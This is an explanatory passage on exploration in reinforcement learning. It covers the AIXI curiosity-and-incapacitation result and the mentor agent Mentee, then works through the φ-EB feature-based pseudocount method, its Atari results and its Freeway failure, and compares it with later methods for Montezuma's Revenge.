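But exploring that much is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The paper uses the word "incapacitated" because an advanced agent in the real world that could not even destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act.

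The proof needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that rewards do not stay near the maximum forever. Suppose the agent tries a course of action a hundred times and then gives it up. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal rewards forever after the hundred-and-first try. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must keep trying every computable course of action, including the ones that might destroy it. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 of them. A slightly weaker version of the result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

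This makes AIXI's lack of curiosity look less like a defect, and Cohen and colleagues say it "seems like reasonable behavior" for AIXI to decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk. They show how such an agent stops exploring with an example that involves no physical danger. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% prior chance that it never gives a reward. With a discount of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, and the agent does better never to try it again.

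AIXI's caution is also unreliable. Its estimate of a danger stays high only while it avoids the danger, and falls if it is exposed and survives. Its initial caution depends on its prior, which in turn depends on the reference computer used to measure the length of programs. Changing that computer alters the error bounds of Solomonoff's prediction method only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee is known for AIXI. A commenter in the forum thread *New intro textbook on AIXI* says this work made the 2024 textbook less optimistic about convergence guarantees than Hutter's earlier book.

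Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor who already knows the dangers. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Mentee therefore doesn't have to learn from its own fatal mistakes, provided the mentor can be trusted not to make them. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control tends to zero. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

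## How did the 2017 paper make an agent explore, and how well did it work?

*Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* gives an agent extra reward for reaching states whose features it has rarely seen. An agent with this bonus scored about seven times as much on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as a similar agent that explored at random, but it scored nothing on Freeway, where random exploration worked well.

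### Why visit counts stop working

The most common exploration method is ε-greedy, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but takes a random one with a small probability ε. This works badly when rewards are far apart. For example, random actions rarely produce the sequence needed to earn the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge. Sasikumar explains that the agent has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to reach a key.

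Count-based exploration is more deliberate. The agent counts its visits to each state and adds a bonus of β/√N to the reward, where N is the count and β sets the bonus's strength. With β = 0.05, a state with one visit gets a bonus of 0.05, and a state with 100 visits gets 0.005. For small worlds, researchers have proved limits on how much experience such an agent needs before it behaves almost optimally. For the method closest to Martin's, however, the limit grows with the square of the number of states.

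An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, each in one of 128 colours, so the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice. Nearly every state's visit count stays at zero, so all unvisited states look equally new and the bonus gives the agent no direction.

Marc Bellemare and colleagues had found a way around this in 2016. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen was, given the screens seen so far, and converted the probability into a pseudocount, which can be above zero for an unvisited screen that resembles visited ones. But screens can be new in ways that don't matter. Sasikumar gives the example of MP-EB, an earlier exploration method that did worse on the game Q*bert than the same learner without it. The colours change at the second level while the task stays the same, and MP-EB treated the whole level as unfamiliar.

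Martin and his co-authors proposed measuring novelty with the features the agent already uses to estimate value. They argued that these features must be relevant to the task, since otherwise they would not give good value estimates. The agent also no longer needs a second description of the screen for exploration.

### From features to a bonus

The algorithm, φ-Exploration Bonus (φ-EB), describes each state by a feature vector φ, which is a list of M numbers. In the experiments, each number is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. After t steps, the algorithm estimates how common each feature's value has been and multiplies the estimates:

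$$\rho_t^i(\phi_i)=\frac{N_t(\phi_i)+\tfrac12}{t+1},\qquad \rho_t(\phi)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}\rho_t^i(\phi_i)$$

Here $N_t(\phi_i)$ is the number of past steps at which feature i had this value. The added half keeps the estimate above zero for a value that has never occurred. Without it, one such value would make the whole product zero.

The next step turns this probability into a count. If the agent had seen a state N times in n steps, the state's probability would be N/n, and one more visit would raise it to (N+1)/(n+1). The algorithm therefore calculates the probability before and after it records the state once more, and solves the two equations for N. Writing ρ′ for the later probability, this gives

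$$\hat N_t(s)=\frac{\rho_t(\phi)\,\bigl(1-\rho'_t(\phi)\bigr)}{\rho'_t(\phi)-\rho_t(\phi)},\qquad \text{bonus}=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\hat N_t(s)}}$$

The agent adds the bonus to the game's reward and learns from the sum.

The paper gives an example with three features, in which the agent has seen the vector (0,1,0) three times and nothing else. It stops at the probabilities, but the same numbers lead to a bonus for each state with β = 0.05:

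| State | Actual visits | Probability before | Probability after | Pseudocount | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0) | 3 | 0.670 | 0.729 | 3.07 | 0.029 |
| (1,1,0) | 0 | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.49 | 0.071 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

An ordinary count is zero for both (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). Their pseudocounts are different because (1,1,0) differs from the agent's experience in one feature and (1,0,1) in all three.

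The method needs little computation and memory because it stores one probability per feature and no past states. At each step, as Sasikumar shows, the program multiplies every stored probability by (t+1)/(t+2), then adds 1/(t+2) to the probability of each feature that is present. All the features that have never appeared share a single estimate, so the work grows only with the number of features seen so far. This matters in practice because the feature set for the Atari games has 114,702,400 possible features.

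### What the theorem guarantees

The authors also prove a result that connects the count to similarity. It concerns a simpler "naive" pseudocount, which is the number of steps multiplied by the state's probability:

$$\tilde N_t(s)=t\,\rho_t(\phi)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{t}\mathrm{Sim}(\phi,\phi_k)$$

Sim is the share of features on which two states agree. The proof uses plain frequencies, without the added half. A product of probabilities never exceeds their average, which here equals the state's average similarity to past states. A state unlike any the agent has visited therefore always has a low count and a high bonus.

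The converse does not hold, because a state that is similar to past states can still have a low count. With plain frequencies, (1,1,0) agrees with each of the three past states on two features out of three, for a total similarity of 2. But its naive pseudocount is 0, the same as for (1,0,1), whose total similarity is 0. The difference between similarity and count grows with the number of features. If a state has 100 features and each has a value that occurred in 90% of past steps, the average similarity is 0.9, but the product of the frequencies is about 0.00003.

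Martin and his co-authors expect a similar result for the pseudocount they used, which performed better in their tests. The bound cannot hold exactly for it, because (0,1,0) in the example has a total similarity of 3 and a pseudocount of 3.07.

### The Atari experiment

Martin and his co-authors tested φ-EB on five games where exploration is hard. Rewards are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Freeway, and frequent in Frostbite and Q*bert. An agent that loses all its lives just starts the game again, so exploration doesn't carry the permanent danger analysed in the 2016 paper.

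The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that moves its estimate of an action's value towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next action. The parameter λ sets how far credit for a reward spreads back to earlier actions. The agent used the Blob-PROST features, which Yitao Liang, Marlos Machado and two colleagues had designed to imitate what a deep network learns from Atari screens. These features record the relative positions of blobs, which are groups of neighbouring pixels of the same colour. One feature might record a green blob a certain distance above a blue one. Others capture movement by comparing blob positions with those five frames earlier.

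The baseline used the same learner and features with ε-greedy exploration. Both agents trained for 100 million frames, or 80 million on Q*bert. Each trained agent's score is an average over 500 games.

| Game | Trials | With φ-EB | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 | 2745.4 | 399.5 |
| Venture | 5 | 1169.2 | 0.0 |
| Frostbite | 2 | 2770.1 | 1394.3 |
| Q*bert | 2 | 4111.8 | 3895.3 |
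| Freeway | 2 | 0.0 | 29.9 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the baseline agent learned to fetch the key but rarely left the first room. When it did, Sasikumar reports, it went left and died at once in the laser beams. The φ-EB agent learned to time its way through the lasers and visited up to 14 of the level's 24 rooms. The program's logs also contain an example of the bonus working as intended. The agent found a reward at a dead end and kept returning there for several games. Meanwhile, the novelty of the opposite direction slowly rose, and the agent eventually turned round and explored further.

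In Venture, the baseline never scored. The empty space where the φ-EB agent started soon stopped being novel to it, so the agent began to follow the walls and found a room entrance. Inside, it learned to shoot the robots guarding the treasure.

According to Sasikumar's thesis, the φ-EB agent explored by taking some random actions as well as by using its bonus. The team kept the random actions because some value estimates were far too high early in training, and an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would repeat it for a very long time. They also tried choosing these actions according to their exploratory value, which helped at first but made no difference in the long run. The experiment therefore compares random exploration with and without the bonus, which is still a fair test of whether the bonus helps.

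### Why did the agent fail at Freeway?

In Freeway, a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a busy road. With β = 0.05, the agent stood still and collected bonuses because the moving traffic kept producing feature combinations the agent had not seen. With β = 0.035, it did slightly better than the baseline. The published table shows the score for β = 0.05, but the learning curve shows the run with β = 0.035.

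Under these formulas, the bonus grows quickly with the number of new features, so it could compete with the game's own reward. Suppose that, late in training, k features appear for the first time together and everything else looks as usual. One more sighting roughly triples the estimated probability of each new feature, so the pseudocount is about 1/(3ᵏ − 1). With β = 0.05, one new feature brings a bonus of about 0.07, five bring 0.78, and ten bring about 12, compared with a reward of 1 for a crossing. Blob-PROST describes pairs of blobs, so a single car in a new position can create many new features at once. Sasikumar concedes that such features are strongly correlated, but defends treating them as independent, saying that it is fast, has precedent and gave good results.

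Freeway also weakens the argument for using value features to measure novelty. A feature set can support good value estimates and still contain many features irrelevant to the task. The learner can give those features weights close to zero, but the pseudocount doesn't depend on the weights, so a new traffic pattern counts as novel like anything else. Martin and his coauthors read the failure as support for their view that novelty should depend on task-relevant features, which it is, but it also shows that their method doesn't guarantee that it will.

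Researchers were still working on this problem nine years later, including Machado, who had helped to design Blob-PROST. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent called Wayfarer that learns its own features and rewards itself for changing them. One component trains the network to work out which action the agent took from the screens before and after it. Without this component, the most prominent feature learned in Freeway followed the two slowest cars, which the agent cannot influence, rather than the chicken's position on the road.

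### How strong was the evidence?

The results for Montezuma's Revenge and Venture are convincing because the gaps are large, each game had five trials, and the two agents differed only in how they explored. The results for Frostbite and Q*bert rest on two trials each, and a lead of under 6% on Q*bert could easily be chance, although φ-EB was ahead throughout training. The team ran so few trials because its computing power was limited. Training took weeks on some games, and the team could not run the 200 million frames that other groups were using.

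The choice of β also favours φ-EB somewhat. According to Sasikumar, the team tried several values on the chosen games and picked 0.05 because it worked best on all of them except Freeway. They did not test this value on other games. The Freeway result suggests that this matters, since reducing β by 30% took φ-EB from a score of zero to a slight lead.

The comparison with other groups' algorithms is harder to interpret. On Montezuma's Revenge, φ-EB had the second-highest score reported at the time, behind the 3459 of DDQN-PC, which combined Bellemare's pseudocounts with a deep network. Both peaked at 6600, and DDQN-PC visited 15 rooms. The conference paper gives 100 million training frames for DDQN-PC's score, but the thesis gives 200 million, so the two algorithms may not have been compared on equal terms. On Venture, φ-EB came third, close behind the leaders, and Sasikumar cites a score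 of only 82.2 for Bellemare's method. Deep networks did much better than φ-EB on Q*bert, where the best scored 19,220.

These algorithms differ in their learners as well as their exploration methods, and Sasikumar acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which of the two produced a given score. Later evidence makes the Montezuma result look less remarkable. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained a standard deep learner with no exploration bonus, and it scored 2497, almost as much as φ-EB. But it needed nearly 2 billion frames, about twenty times as many as φ-EB, so φ-EB still learned much more efficiently.

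The method's dependence on fixed features was the limitation that mattered most for its future. A deep network changes its features as it learns, so counts collected for the old features soon lose their meaning. Martin and his coauthors concede that it is "not obvious" how to combine a method like theirs with the deep networks behind most of the recent progress. Sasikumar was more hopeful, suggesting that an extension should be possible because φ-EB needs only a set of features. The team had no time to test this.

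### Montezuma's Revenge since 2017

The 2017 scores are now of historical interest. Random network distillation (RND), a method by Burda and colleagues, averaged 8152 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4753 for an average human player. It uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first one's output for the screens the agent sees. Predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens, so the prediction error can serve as the exploration bonus. Unlike φ-EB, RND has a stable measure of novelty that doesn't rely on hand-designed features, because the random network never changes.

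RND agents often found 22 of the level's 24 rooms but seldom finished it. The last room is behind two locked doors and each key opens only one, so the agent must save two keys and give up the immediate rewards for using them earlier. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus handles short-term choices well but not plans this long.

Methods that can return to earlier points in a game scored much higher. Go-Explore, by Ecoffet and colleagues, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, goes back to one of them and explores from there. It groups similar situations into cells, which again requires deciding which differences count. One version uses cells chosen by hand. *TopoExplore* (2026) describes the cells for Montezuma's Revenge as consisting of the level, the room, the keys held and the player's approximate position. A version without such knowledge of the game averaged 43,791.

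In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), Mhammedi and Cohan raised the average score to 196,312, with a best run of 263,111. Their search runs many copies of the game with mostly random actions. When one copy loses a life, it restarts from the position of the surviving copy with the highest score. If scores are tied, it uses the copy whose state is least familiar according to RND. A deep network then learns to play from the best routes, starting near the end of each route and working backwards. The search failed when the researchers removed the novelty measure, so the method still depends on novelty, although the agent no longer receives it as a reward.

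| Method | Average score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| φ-EB (2017) | 2,745 | 100 million frames, hand-designed features |
| RND (2018) | 8,152 | about 2 billion frames, 128 copies of the game |
| Go-Explore (2021) | 43,791 | can return to saved positions |
| Wayfarer (2026) | 4,187 | 200 million frames, one copy of the game |
| Mhammedi and Cohan's search (2026) | 196,312 | can return to saved positions, 400 million frames per search plus later training |

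The test conditions differ, so only the large gaps in score mean much. Wayfarer's conditions are the closest to φ-EB's, since it plays a single copy of the game from start to finish and cannot restore earlier positions. Its average score is more than double the 1829 of DreamerV3, a leading agent that learns partly from imagined experience, but it is still below the human average, so the game remains hard for agents with this restriction.

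*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a newer bonus that tracks learning progress, so an agent stops getting a bonus for events it can't learn to predict, such as static on a television. In the paper's tests, the agent began to score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

None of these later methods uses φ-EB's feature-based pseudocount. Burda and colleagues discuss pseudocounts as an earlier approach but credit Bellemare's group and do not cite Martin's paper. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes φ-EB as a successor to Bellemare's work that applies the same idea to features instead of whole screens.
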